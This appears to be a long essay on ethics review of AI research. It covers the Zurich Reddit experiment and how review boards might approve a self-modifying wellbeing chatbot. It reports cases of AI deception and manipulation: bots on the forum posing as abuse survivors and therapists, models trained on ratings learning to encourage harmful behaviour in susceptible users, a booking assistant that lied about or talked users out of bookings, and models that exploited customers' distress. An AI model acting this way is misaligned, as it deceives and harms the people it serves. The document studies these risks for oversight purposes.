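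The committee couldn't have examined the models that wrote the replies, because they came out after its review. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, and Meta released Llama 3.1 in July.

The researchers had told the moderators about a provision for group applications, which teams can submit before defining every study in detail. Under the university's 2025 guide, such an application can cover up to four years of work. The committee expects plans to change and requires a new application only if a change turns a "no" on its ethics checklist into a "yes". The researchers do this check themselves. The University of Zurich's *Tipps zur Erstellung eines Ethik-Antrags* (2025), a shorter page of advice, is slightly stricter and calls for another review if an answer becomes "yes" or "maybe".

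A rule like this catches new kinds of risk but can miss an increase in a risk the team has already declared. A team that has answered "yes" to a question about deceiving participants could switch from posting anonymous arguments to posting as invented rape survivors without changing its answer.

People made all of these changes. The abstract describes no step in which the system learned from the deltas it won, so it was not modifying itself. The researchers also had about seven months between the committee's review and their first comment to report a new plan. Even so, the approval no longer matched the study they ran. If the system had retrained itself on its winning replies, it might have drifted toward survivor stories without anyone deciding that it should, and the researchers would have had no decision to report.

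It also became unclear which institution was responsible for the study. The university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before starting the experiment, and that the researchers were therefore responsible. Yet the team gave the moderators a Zurich approval number, and the university later issued the principal investigator a formal warning. Cornell had also distanced itself from the Facebook study, although a company ran that experiment. A sensible rule would be that an approval lapses when the lead researcher leaves, unless the new employer takes it over.

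### The defense and the criticism

The researchers wrote to the moderators on March 17, 2025, after they had stopped collecting data. The moderators complained to the university, waited for its reply and told the forum on April 26.

The researchers argued that people on r/ChangeMyView ask for arguments against their own views, that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. In an email quoted by Bhaskar (2025) in *CMV subreddit infiltrated by bots for an unethical university experiment*, they added that the study's potential benefits "substantially outweigh its risks". The university at first took a similar view, telling the moderators that the project yielded important insights, that risks such as trauma were minimal, and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate.

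Part of this defense is reasonable. Earlier experiments on AI persuasion mostly used paid participants who knew researchers were watching them, and people may well respond differently in an ordinary argument. The moderators replied that OpenAI had already studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's posts. Alpert and Adams explain that OpenAI recruited testers to evaluate the arguments. This method is far less intrusive, but a tester's rating isn't the same as a concession from the person who holds the opinion.

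The claim that the study required total secrecy is weaker. Swissinfo cites two Irish misinformation researchers, Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, who describe telling participants about a study in general terms and revealing its exact purpose at the end. Forum posters could have agreed in advance that some replies might come from AI, without knowing which ones. Some would have become suspicious, and the results would have been harder to apply to people who expect no AI, but the study would still have been informative.

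The moderators say they would have refused the experiment if the researchers had asked. But one of them told Retraction Watch that they are happy to help researchers who approach them first, and pointed to a list of studies the forum had taken part in (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*).

Much of the criticism concerned the forum as a whole. Sarah Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members would still trust that they were arguing with people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), the Coalition for Independent Technology Research argued that the experiment also harmed the marginalized groups that the bots impersonated and the public's trust in science. It warned that companies use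 such scandals as an excuse to restrict outside research while continuing to experiment on their own users. Dominique Sprumont, who heads the research ethics commission of the Swiss canton of Vaud, objected to the deliberate breach of a community's rules and called the study's scientific quality "more than dubious".

These critics argue more convincingly that the experiment damaged trust than that it injured individuals. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, cited the angry forum discussion as evidence of harm, and it does show that many members felt wronged. None of these accounts documents lasting harm to any individual. But like Facebook's researchers, the team did not measure distress, so the university had little basis for its confidence that the risk of trauma was minimal.

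In early May the researchers apologized, expressing regret for "the discomfort that the study may have caused". They promised not to publish the results and permanently stopped using the data. A journalist interviewed on Alabama Public Radio (2025) described them as fairly defiant at first and said that they had backtracked because of the furor.

### What a committee would normally ask

In the Horizons interview *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, set out the usual conditions for conducting a study without consent. The Zurich experiment meets these conditions poorly.

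| Hurst's condition | The Zurich experiment |
|---|---|
| The risks are only those of daily life | Probably not met. Hurst thinks the invented trauma therapist would have ruled this out |
| No other method can answer the question | Debatable, since other methods exist but measure something slightly different |
| The knowledge seems worth the loss of consent | The university thought so, and the moderators did not |
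| Participants learn of the study as soon as possible and can withdraw their data | Members learned of it from the moderators, 40 days after the researchers had written to them |
| Whoever is responsible for the community agrees | Not met, because the researchers asked nobody |

The last condition originally concerned research in rural communities, but Hurst also applies it to schools, where researchers ask the administration before they start. She thinks the moderators deserved the same treatment because they have taken on a duty to protect the forum. She would have required their permission and a debriefing that let participants withdraw their data.

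Hurst admits that she might not have predicted that the AI would pose as a trauma therapist or an abuse victim, so a careful committee could have worked through all five conditions and still underestimated the risk. The moderators oppose undisclosed AI, so asking them would have prevented this experiment. But a more permissive forum might have agreed and then received the same invented stories.

The committee could have learned more by asking for sample replies. If 42.9% of replies include a false claim of identity, a random sample of ten has a better than 99% chance of containing at least one such reply. This assumes a pilot version would have behaved like the one that ran on Reddit, so the team would have needed to send new samples whenever it changed the models or instructions.

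### What has changed since

The university announced in 2025 that the committee intended to review studies more strictly and to coordinate with online communities before experiments on their platforms. The committee's September 2025 guide doesn't mention such coordination, and it keeps the four-year group applications. It requires researchers to explain any deception as soon as they finish collecting data. If they collected data covertly, they must also get participants' written consent before using it. The University of Zurich's *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2026) still lets the person responsible for a study decide whether it needs an application. The committee may be stricter in practice than its documents suggest.

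Reddit promised to do more to verify that its users are human, according to Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025). As of November 2026, Reddit still asked accounts to prove they were human only when it suspected a bot, Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) reports. That policy depends on Reddit's ability to detect bots, and Reddit had failed to remove 13 of the experiment's 34 accounts before the moderators' announcement.

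Reddit also said in 2025 that it was sending formal legal demands to the university and the researchers. The university opened an internal investigation. Neither Reddit nor the university appears to have announced an outcome. Zurich's data protection commissioner, Dominika Blonski, was concerned that the profiling might have broken the law, but told Swissinfo that her office first had to determine whether to investigate the university or the individual researchers.

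## Weighing risks and benefits before the behaviour is known

Zurich's ethics committee reviewed a written plan, and the invented identities appeared only when the AI accounts started posting. A board reviewing the wellbeing chatbot has a harder job, because it must weigh the risks of behavior the chatbot hasn't learned yet.

### The test a board applies

Under section 46.111 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), investigators must minimize the risks to participants, and the remaining risks must be reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and knowledge. Where appropriate, minimizing risk includes using procedures that participants would undergo anyway for diagnosis or treatment.

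The board counts only the risks and benefits that the research adds. If a participant already sees a therapist, the board leaves out the risks and benefits of that therapy. The regulation contains no formula for weighing the rest, and no common unit for comparing a participant's bad night with a scientific finding, so two careful boards can reach different answers. But both must first estimate how likely each harm is, how bad it would be and who would suffer it.

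A team can get reasonable estimates of a locked chatbot's risks from a pilot. If 300 test conversations with people in crisis produce no harmful reply, the board can be about 95% confident that the true rate of harmful replies is below 1%. Once the chatbot starts rewriting its instructions, that estimate applies only to the original version. The probability of harm later in the study also depends on who enrolls, because participants' ratings guide the changes, and the board decides before anyone has enrolled.

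The size of the harm can change too. If the chatbot gives itself a memory, it could reveal a secret that the January version would have forgotten. A board also can't work out the damage from how often a chatbot misbehaves. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which reports experiments with people in the US, the UK and India, measures separately how often a model tries to manipulate people and how well the attempts work. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Akbulut and colleagues, with 10,101 participants, in which a model's tendency to manipulate did not reliably predict its success.

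Estimates of benefit are no more reliable than estimates of risk. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a social chat model that its developers took through 15 versions. After the public launch, they compared each new version with the previous one by how much people used it. A reward model (a model trained to predict which replies people will prefer) rated version 12 higher in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations, an unusually high score. In a live test, one of the two measures of engagement then fell by 2.9% and the other barely moved. The developers now treat a very high score as a warning. They could detect the problem because they measured engagement, the outcome they wanted, separately from the reward model's score. A team that wants to improve wellbeing but measures only ratings would miss a similar problem.

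### When the average hides the harm

Suppose that the January version of the chatbot helps everyone a little, and that the March version helps 98% of participants more but badly harms the other 2%. With 200 participants, the figures might look like this:

| Version | Effect on each of 196 participants | Effect on each of the other 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.50 |
| March | +1 | −20 | +0.58 |

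The March average is

(0.98 × 1) + (0.02 × −20) = 0.98 − 0.40 = +0.58

A system that keeps whichever version has the higher average would switch to the March version and record an improvement, even though one participant in fifty was badly harmed. The average would stay positive until the four harmed participants each lost 49 units, or until almost 5% of participants each lost 20.

Average ratings can make harm to a few participants even harder to see. On a scale from 1 to 5, if 196 participants give a 5 and four unhappy participants give a 1, the average is still 4.92. If those four enjoy the conversations that are harming them, they may also give a 5, and the average will then be 5.

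Boards approve studies in which most people gain and a few suffer badly, including many drug trials that carry a small risk of a severe reaction. This is easier to justify when nobody can tell in advance who will react, because everyone then faces the same risk and can decide whether to accept it. In the chatbot study, the four could be people who were already in distress in January. Their risk would be far higher than 2%, so an average over all 200 participants would mislead them about what they were agreeing to.

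The board should therefore judge the risk separately for each group it can recognize, and not let benefits to one group offset harms to another. The regulation supports this by requiring fair selection of participants, and additional safeguards when some are likely to be vulnerable to coercion or undue influence. If the team excludes distressed people, which is the obvious safeguard, it will be testing a wellbeing chatbot on the people who need it least.

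Makridis, Boese and colleagues (2023), in *Informing the ethical review of human subjects research utilizing artificial intelligence*, warned that medical AI can improve on current practice on average and still do worse for groups that medicine already serves badly. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a milder case involving a recommendation system. Overall figures for the app's home feed improved, but longer measurement showed that users outside the core group were engaging less and returning less. Losing interest in an app is at most a minor harm, but the developers would have missed the decline if they had looked only at the overall figures.

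Small pilots can easily miss a small group of susceptible people. If 2% of people are susceptible, a random pilot of 50 has a 36% chance of including none of them. A pilot would need 149 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one, and researchers could easily dismiss a single bad outcome as bad luck.

### Learning to exploit susceptible users

The 2% in the example could arise by accident, but training can also produce the pattern. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist to people tempted by something harmful, such as drug use. Most simulated users rewarded sound advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement of the harmful behaviour.

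Even when that minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions suggested that these users were gullible or dependent on the therapist, but the model behaved the same way without that hint. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model scored the same as before training.

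The researchers also tried to prevent the behavior. Mixing in safety training data did little, even when it made up 75% of the total. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but it could backfire. In one case, this filter stopped a booking assistant from lying about failed bookings, and the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to spot.

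These were small models from 2024, and the researchers had designed the users' weaknesses themselves, so the 2% is not an estimate of how many real people are susceptible. They noted that repeating the experiment on real users might raise its own ethical problems.

There is some evidence that real users reward harmful conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025. They found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations, and signs that the user was severely vulnerable in about one in 300. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgments or actions got more thumbs-up than average.

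At these rates, if 200 participants each talked to the chatbot once a day for a year, about 55 of their 73,000 conversations would have severe potential for distortion and about 240 would involve a severely vulnerable person. The numbers would probably be higher for a wellbeing chatbot, because moderate or severe potential for distortion was more common in conversations about relationships (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%). The classifiers measured only potential, though, so most of the conversations they flagged may have done no harm.

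People in general don't seem to reward flattery much. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large collections of human choices between AI replies. People chose the more agreeable reply only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the preference was often strongest where the user deserved agreement. This is reassuring about the average participant, but we learn little from it about the unusual 2%. Developers also already train on live reactions. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a 2025 system by Han and colleagues that learned to predict users' positive reactions. The system produced a gain in live use, but also pressure to game the reward.

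### Harm to a few or to everyone

Later work suggests that models trained on ratings don't always single out susceptible users. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained a small model on the reactions of simulated users and varied only the share who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then gave the model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum members had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

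Before training, the model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they weren't in the wrong and named no fault of theirs. Training raised that figure by three to four points for every 10 percentage points of validation-seekers among the training users, and left it unchanged when there were none. Asking for honesty hardly helped, as the figure rose by 11 points for at-fault posters who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong and by 13 points for those who made no request.

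The researchers used two measures from signal detection theory to test whether the model had become worse at telling blameless posters from at-fault ones or more willing to clear posters in general. H is the share of blameless posters that the model clears, and F is the share of at-fault posters that it clears. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve.

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

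c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means that the chatbot separates the two groups better, and a higher c means that it clears people less readily. Before training, H was 0.61 and F was 0.34, so d′ was about 0.69 and c about 0.07. Raising the share of validation-seekers from zero to 50% lowered c by 0.46 and raised d′ by 0.12. A reviewer who tested only whether the chatbot could tell good conduct from bad would therefore find a small improvement, even though it now cleared roughly half of the at-fault posters instead of a third.

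In these runs, the model had no information about what each user wanted. When the researchers stated the user's goal during training, the model did target users who wanted validation, clearing them at least 96% of the time whether or not they were at fault, and it became stricter with the others. So a chatbot that can't tell its users apart may lower its standards for all of them, while one that stores information about each participant may concentrate the harm on a few. This evidence comes from one small model and simulated users, but it gives a board good reason to ask what the chatbot can find out about each person.

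Giving a model information about a user can also do harm, even without further training. When Bhattacharjee's team placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of about 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, so a board should ask which model a study uses.

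Instructions can have a similar effect. Jiang and colleagues gave 15 models a hidden business goal, such as persuading an airline customer to take a voucher instead of a larger refund. Fourteen pursued the goal, and 12 used the customer's distress or money trouble as an argument for it. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol was the exception and pushed the goal in at most 2.1% of replies. People wrote these instructions, but a chatbot that rewrites its own could in principle arrive at something similar, such as "keep people talking". Reading the replies might not expose it, since the best detectors identified exploitative replies with 79% accuracy and general-purpose models asked to judge them averaged at most 62%.

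### How much reviewers must understand

Nobody can fully explain how a language model arrives at a reply, but that alone may not be a reason for a board to reject a study of one. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without agreeing on how it works, and regulators approve drugs on evidence of what they do to patients, without requiring a full explanation of how they do it.

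Earlier safety tests are good support for a study of a chatbot that stays fixed, but weaker support for a study of one that changes. A lithium trial remains relevant because next year's tablets will contain the same chemical. If a chatbot modifies itself after being tested in January, the results may not apply to the version that participants use later.

A team could test the learning procedure, treating each version as one sample of what it produces, but a pilot would give only limited evidence about later versions. Suppose a pilot runs for 60 nights, with one new version each night, and finds no harmful version. If the versions were independent samples, the team could be 95% confident that fewer than 4.9% of versions are harmful, which would still allow about 18 harmful versions in a year. The versions aren't independent, though, because each builds on the one before and ratings may keep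 pushing in the same direction, so 60 nights without a harmful version are weak evidence about night 200.

Reviewers therefore need some understanding of what causes the system's behaviour, though they do not need to understand its weights. They need to know what earns the system a reward, whose reactions supply it, what the system can learn about each person and which parts of itself it can change. Someone who knew only the reward and the mix of users in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues could have predicted which way the model's behaviour would shift.

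Boards sometimes lack far more basic facts, such as whether a study involves AI at all. Makridis and colleagues piloted a set of extra questions about AI for review boards at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. One board received a proposal to detect lung cancer with a blood test, from a sponsor with "AI" in its name. The protocol was so unclear that the board had to assume AI was involved. After several rounds of questions, the board learned that the sponsor had no AI product. Reviewers liked the extra questions, but none of the questions covers whether the system will keep changing once participants are using it.

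In its toolkit, the MRCT Center asks reviewers to find out whether an algorithm is locked or adaptive, what limits its adaptations have, and what would prompt a new review or a return to an earlier version. It accepts that boards may not get complete information about proprietary systems, and advises them to consult experts. But an expert can't supply what a company refuses to disclose. If a team can't find out what its chatbot is rewarded for, the board would be justified in treating the missing information as a risk in itself.

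### Review in three stages

Approving a project in steps can avoid the need to judge everything at the start. *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)* (Eto, Miller and colleagues, 2026) matches the review to how close the AI has come to affecting people. The University of Washington bases its staged review on this framework.

| Stage | What the AI does | What the board mainly examines |
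|---|---|---|
| 1. Training | Learns from existing data, and nobody acts on its outputs | The source and quality of the data, whom they represent, consent and privacy |
| 2. Evaluation | Produces outputs that people rate or compare but don't act on | Accuracy, bias across groups, and barriers that keep outputs out of real decisions |
| 3. Real-world use | Influences what happens to people | Ways to override the AI, disclosure, monitoring and a plan for shutting it down |

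Before development begins, the team states what the system is for, whom it serves, where it will operate and which decisions it must not make. The team then builds up evidence from one stage to the next. A board doesn't have to demand a full safety case for an algorithm that has only been run on old records, but the team can't use good results on those records to claim that its product helps people.

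Eto and colleagues refined the framework by discussing fictitious cases with reviewers around the country, and they report that at least 21 institutions have adopted or adapted it. They criticize the Veterans Affairs pilot for reporting reviewers' attitudes without showing that participants were safer. Their own evidence has much the same weakness, since it consists mainly of adoption and favorable feedback.

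The stages work well if the system stops learning before people start using it, but the wellbeing chatbot goes through all three every day. At night it learns from ratings and tests its new instructions, and in the morning participants use the result. The framework lets projects return to earlier stages, but if each new version needed the board's permission to move forward again, the board would have to give permission 365 times in a year-long study.

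Eto and colleagues provide for adaptive systems in stage 3. The team must decide in advance what it will measure, how often, who will act on the results and which findings will change or stop the study. Someone must also evaluate any material change to the model's behavior, training data or intended function, to decide whether it needs new approval. Since the chatbot's training data change every night, the definition of "material" determines how often someone must do this. At this stage, review combines limits that the board approves in advance with monitoring during the study.

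A less obvious problem with stage 2 is that testing a fixed version shows only how that version behaves. The model in the therapist experiment gave mostly sound advice until users' ratings taught it otherwise, so a board that examined it before that training would have found little to worry about. The team should therefore rehearse the learning in stage 2 with simulated participants, including a small share who reward harmful replies, and report the results for that group separately. Zhang's team used 12,800 simulated conversations in each main training run, which many AI research groups could manage. If the chatbot learns to behave badly in the simulation, the team has a strong reason to change the reward before enrolling anyone. Good behaviour there would not prove the chatbot safe, because real people might teach it things the simulated participants did not.

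The team could also fit the chatbot to the framework by separating learning from use. It could collect ratings for a month, train a candidate version offline, have people evaluate it, and only then release it to participants. A board could realistically review 12 versions a year. The chatbot would improve more slowly, and the study could no longer answer questions about nightly learning. If the team does not want to study nightly learning, these are minor drawbacks, and the duty to minimize risk arguably requires the team to accept them.

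### Effects beyond the study

Under the regulation, boards should not count the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" as risks. If health services later dismissed counselors because the chatbot had done well, that harm would therefore be excluded.

This limit is reasonable because boards exist to protect participants, and their members have no special skill at predicting what society will do with a finding. If they tried, they could block research because they disliked its likely conclusions, and the same proposal could pass at one university and fail at another. Almost any important study could have bad consequences somewhere, so such a review would have no obvious stopping point.

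SACHRP made the case against this rule in *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022), pointing out that the rules treat wide benefits and wide harms differently. A board may count the value of new knowledge to society, but not the harm that applying it could do. Suppose a company might later give the March chatbot to a million people, helping 980,000 of them and badly harming 20,000. The board could count the possible help in favour of approval but could not count the possible harm against it. The committee thought that the most important harms of AI research fall on groups, for example through profiling or reinforcing existing bias, and that most boards would read the rule as preventing them from protecting people against these harms.

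SACHRP thought that many of these harms reach well beyond any one institution, and that leaving them entirely to local boards would make protections inconsistent. It recommended that HHS create forums where affected groups could be heard, and issue formal guidance so that the department considers benefits and harms to groups when it funds AI research. It also urged HHS to reconsider what counts as identifiable or private information. The recommendations mostly concern research on large datasets, so they offer little help with studies of a chatbot that learns from its participants.

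A self-modifying system also makes the rule harder to interpret. In most studies, people apply the knowledge after the research ends, but the chatbot applies what it learned one day to the same participants the next. The effects of that learning are ordinary risks of the research and belong in the calculation, though a board could mistake them for future effects and set them aside. The exclusion covers only the effects of using the trained chatbot after the study.

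Stanford University has tried giving the wider questions to a separate body, the Ethics and Society Review. Bernstein and colleagues described it in a 2021 article that SACHRP listed as a resource. Researchers must reflect on the risks their project poses to society before they receive funding, and the review can go through several rounds. This leaves the ethics board free to concentrate on participants and gives the reviewers influence, because researchers need the money. Eto and colleagues call it a valuable step but doubt that institutions with fewer resources could handle the repeated rounds without delays.

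Timing is a bigger drawback for the wellbeing chatbot, because a review before funding takes place even earlier than the ethics board's, when the team knows least about how the chatbot will change. A funder could reduce this problem by paying in installments and repeating the review before each one, using results from the versions participants had used so far.

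## Approving limits on change in advance

In January, a board can decide how far the chatbot may change by March, even though it can't examine versions that don't exist yet. It then approves a range of systems instead of a single one. A change plan defines this range by listing the permitted changes, the test for each new version, and the conditions under which the system must stop or return to an earlier version.

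The Common Rule doesn't mention change plans, but it doesn't seem to rule them out. If the approved protocol describes a kind of change, making that change is arguably part of the research the board approved. On this reading, the chatbot could rewrite its instructions every night without an amendment, as long as each rewrite stayed within the plan.

### The parts of a change plan

A plan for the chatbot study might look like this:

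| Part | Entry for the wellbeing chatbot |
|---|---|
| What may change | The tone and length of replies, and the choice among exercises that a psychologist has approved |
| What may not change | The language model, the memory settings, the reward, the tests, the version log and the ban on advice about medication |
| Test for each new version | At least 188 passes in 200 simulated crisis conversations, then the same again with 200 new ones |
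| Fallback version | The last version that passed, or the January version if that one turns out to be faulty |
| Stopping rule | Learning stops if the version in use scores 90% or lower twice in a row. The chatbot goes offline if it may have contributed to serious harm |

The plan should list every permitted change, so that any other change requires an amendment. A plan that listed only forbidden changes would allow any change that nobody had thought to forbid, such as adding a lasting memory.

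The pass mark is higher than the 90% promised in the consent form because a score on 200 conversations depends partly on luck. If the pass mark were 180, a version whose true rate is exactly 90% would pass about 56% of the time. A pass mark of 188 reduces that to about 3%. It also blocks about a fifth of versions whose true rate is 95%, but this does little harm because participants keep the previous version for another day.

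Nightly learning gives weak versions many chances to pass by luck. If the system proposed a 90% version every night for 60 nights, the chance that at least one would reach 188 would be about 86%. The second round of 200 conversations cuts this to about 6%. These figures assume that the test conversations are new to the system. FDA guidance on medical AI also requires new test data, and says the data should generally come from different sites than the training data.

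For the fallback to work, the team has to keep the old instructions, the memory files and access to the same language model, and to practice switching back. Even a successful switch may be hard on participants, because someone used to the March chatbot could find the January one cold.

Under the stopping rule, if the chatbot starts to fail its tests, the team can stop its learning and leave participants with a version that passed. Removing the chatbot altogether could harm people who rely on it, so the plan reserves that for serious cases and should name another source of support. For changes outside the plan, the MRCT Center suggests agreeing in advance which levels of risk require an amendment and a new review.

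### From adaptive trials to medical devices

Medical researchers already approve some changes in advance. In an adaptive clinical trial, investigators alter the design as results come in, following rules they set before the trial began. For example, they might start with three doses of a drug and drop the least effective one halfway through. They set the rules early partly because repeated checks of the data increase the chance of a false positive. If they checked a useless drug at five evenly spaced points and applied the usual 5% standard each time, it would appear to have an effect in about 14% of trials.

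An adaptive drug trial changes the experiment but not the drug. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from a trial in which the learning algorithm is part of the treatment. The chatbot study is the second kind, so rules about dropping a dose or enrolling more people would not be enough.

In its 2019 discussion paper, the FDA proposed a way to approve changes to the product itself in advance. Manufacturers normally need a new authorization before significantly changing a device, which would make frequent retraining impractical. *When Learning Is Continuous* explains that, under the proposal, a manufacturer would list the types of change it expected to make and describe in an "Algorithm Change Protocol" how it would make them while managing the risks to patients.

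Congress put the idea into law for all kinds of medical devices in December 2022. A manufacturer can now make a significant change without a new application if the change is consistent with a plan the FDA has authorized, called a predetermined change control plan. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) report in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the agency published final guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers can still apply for each change separately.

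FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, describes the three parts of a plan. The description of modifications lists each change, whether software or people will make it, and whether it will reach every copy of the device or only some. The modification protocol covers data, retraining, testing and the procedure for releasing updates. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. It compares each modified version with the original device, which helps expose slow drift.

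One of the agency's examples is an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan lets the manufacturer retrain the software to work faster, as long as its accuracy does not fall below set levels. The manufacturer makes the software 20% faster with equivalent accuracy and can release the update without asking the agency. When the manufacturer later wants to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug, it has to submit a new application because the plan doesn't cover that change.

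The guidance also applies to software that updates itself, which FDA calls "continuous learning", but the agency recommends clear boundaries for automatic updates and a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. "Processes images faster at the same accuracy" is specific enough, but "rewrites its instructions to earn better ratings" describes a goal without specifying what the system will do to reach it.

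The FDA's procedure would not directly cover the chatbot study either, because the agency reviews a plan as part of an application to sell a device (*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2025). A research team can borrow the format, but its own board has to decide whether to accept the plan. There is also no common international standard. *Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Shanmugam, Rajendran and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 56 articles and official documents and found that many called for planning changes in advance, but that regulators differed widely in the evidence they expected.

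### Changing a device during a trial

If the chatbot were a medical device that needed the FDA's permission for its trial, a separate rule would apply to changes. eCFR's *§ 812.35 Supplemental applications* contains the text in force in August 2026. By default, the sponsor (the company or person responsible for the trial) must get the FDA's approval before changing the investigational plan, and the ethics board's approval where appropriate. There are three exceptions:

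| Kind of change | What the sponsor does |
|---|---|
| An emergency departure from the plan to protect a participant's life or physical wellbeing | Acts at once and reports it within five working days of learning of it |
| A development of the device that doesn't significantly alter its design or basic principles of operation, or a protocol change that doesn't affect participants' safety or rights, the balance of risk and benefit, or the science | Makes the change and notifies the FDA within five working days |
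| A minor change to items such as monitoring procedures or consent materials, with no effect on safety, rights or the science | Includes it in the annual report |

The five-day route for devices looks like the best fit for a learning system because it covers changes made in response to information gathered during the trial. But the sponsor must first decide that the change qualifies and have credible information to support it, such as test results or clinical data. The notice must describe the change and summarize that information.

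This works for an engineer who adjusts a sensor twice a year. For a chatbot that changes every night, the notice about Monday's version would be due the following Monday, after six more versions. The sponsor would also have to decide every night whether a change nobody had read was significant. It would be better to put the learning procedure and its limits into the investigational plan from the start, so that the plan covers the nightly updates. The rule doesn't mention systems that learn, so a sponsor would be wise to ask the FDA before relying on this interpretation.

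### Real-world testing under the EU AI Act

Article 60 of the EU AI Act lets developers test high-risk AI systems on people in real-world conditions before the systems go on sale, under a written plan. The Act defines the plan as a document that describes the test's aims and methods, where and how long it will run, who will take part, and how the developer will monitor it. The definition doesn't mention changes to the system during the test, although a developer could describe them under methods or monitoring.

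The EU AI Act's *Article 61* (2024) requires people to give informed consent before they take part in a test. The developer has to explain the test's nature and aims, any inconvenience, the conditions and the expected duration. Under *Article 60*, participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask for their personal data to be permanently deleted. Withdrawal doesn't affect what the developer has already done, so the developer probably wouldn't have to make a system unlearn what it had learned from that person. National authorities can inspect a test unannounced.

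The Act also requires that people be able to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. This is a good safeguard when an AI system sorts job applications, because the employer can reconsider a rejected candidate. It is much weaker for a chatbot, because the team can restore an earlier version within minutes but can't take back a reply that a distressed user has already read.

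Article 60 of the EU AI Act originally covered only systems on a list of high-risk uses, such as hiring and education. Amendments in 2026 extended it to certain products that already fall under EU safety laws. They also added Article 60a, which lets member states set up their own testing frameworks for a further group of products, so what a developer may do with those will depend on the country. Article 61 was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but a team should confirm that date in the amended text. All of these rules concern high-risk systems, which may not include a chatbot that teaches breathing exercises.

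### Oralytics, a trial that learned within limits

Oralytics is an app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth properly. Trella's team tested it from September 2023 to July 2024 on 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles, with the approval of a university ethics board. For 70 days, each patient used an electric toothbrush that recorded their brushing. Twice a day, or 140 times per person, an algorithm based on Thompson sampling decided whether to send a prompt to the patient's phone.

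The algorithm's model of how well prompts work has the same simple linear form as the one in HeartSteps, an earlier project in which an algorithm timed prompts to encourage physical activity.

| Question | Answer for Oralytics |
|---|---|
| What stayed fixed? | The learning procedure, the reward, the two daily decision times, the stock of prompts and the limits on the odds of sending one |
| What did the algorithm learn? | When a prompt helps, given the time of day, recent brushing, recent prompts and whether the person had opened the app the day before |
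| How often did it update? | Every Sunday, using all participants' data |
| What was the fallback? | The last schedule on the phone, or a 50% chance of a prompt if the system couldn't build a new schedule |

Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, give the formula that kept the odds within limits. If x is the estimated advantage of sending a prompt, the algorithm bases the probability of sending it on

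ρ(x) = L_min + (L_max − L_min) / [1 + c·exp(−bx)]^k

where b, c and k are positive constants. The bracket is always greater than 1, so the fraction can never exceed L_max − L_min or fall below zero. Whatever the algorithm learns, the probability therefore stays between L_min and L_max. With limits of 0.2 and 0.8, for example, a participant could expect between 28 and 112 prompts over the 70 days. A reviewer can check this before the trial without knowing anything about the participants.

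The researchers set these limits mainly to make sure they could answer their scientific questions with the data. To protect participants, they also set a minimum and maximum number of prompts, and staff checked the counts every day.

The problems came from the software around the algorithm. Trella and colleagues list seven faults that triggered a fallback. The two largest were two-day outages that affected 23 people in November and 24 in January. Their phones still had instructions because the system produced a new schedule for the full 70 days every morning. The algorithm did not learn from data that arrived damaged or incomplete. Altogether, participants spent 109 person-days on a fallback, about 2% of the trial.

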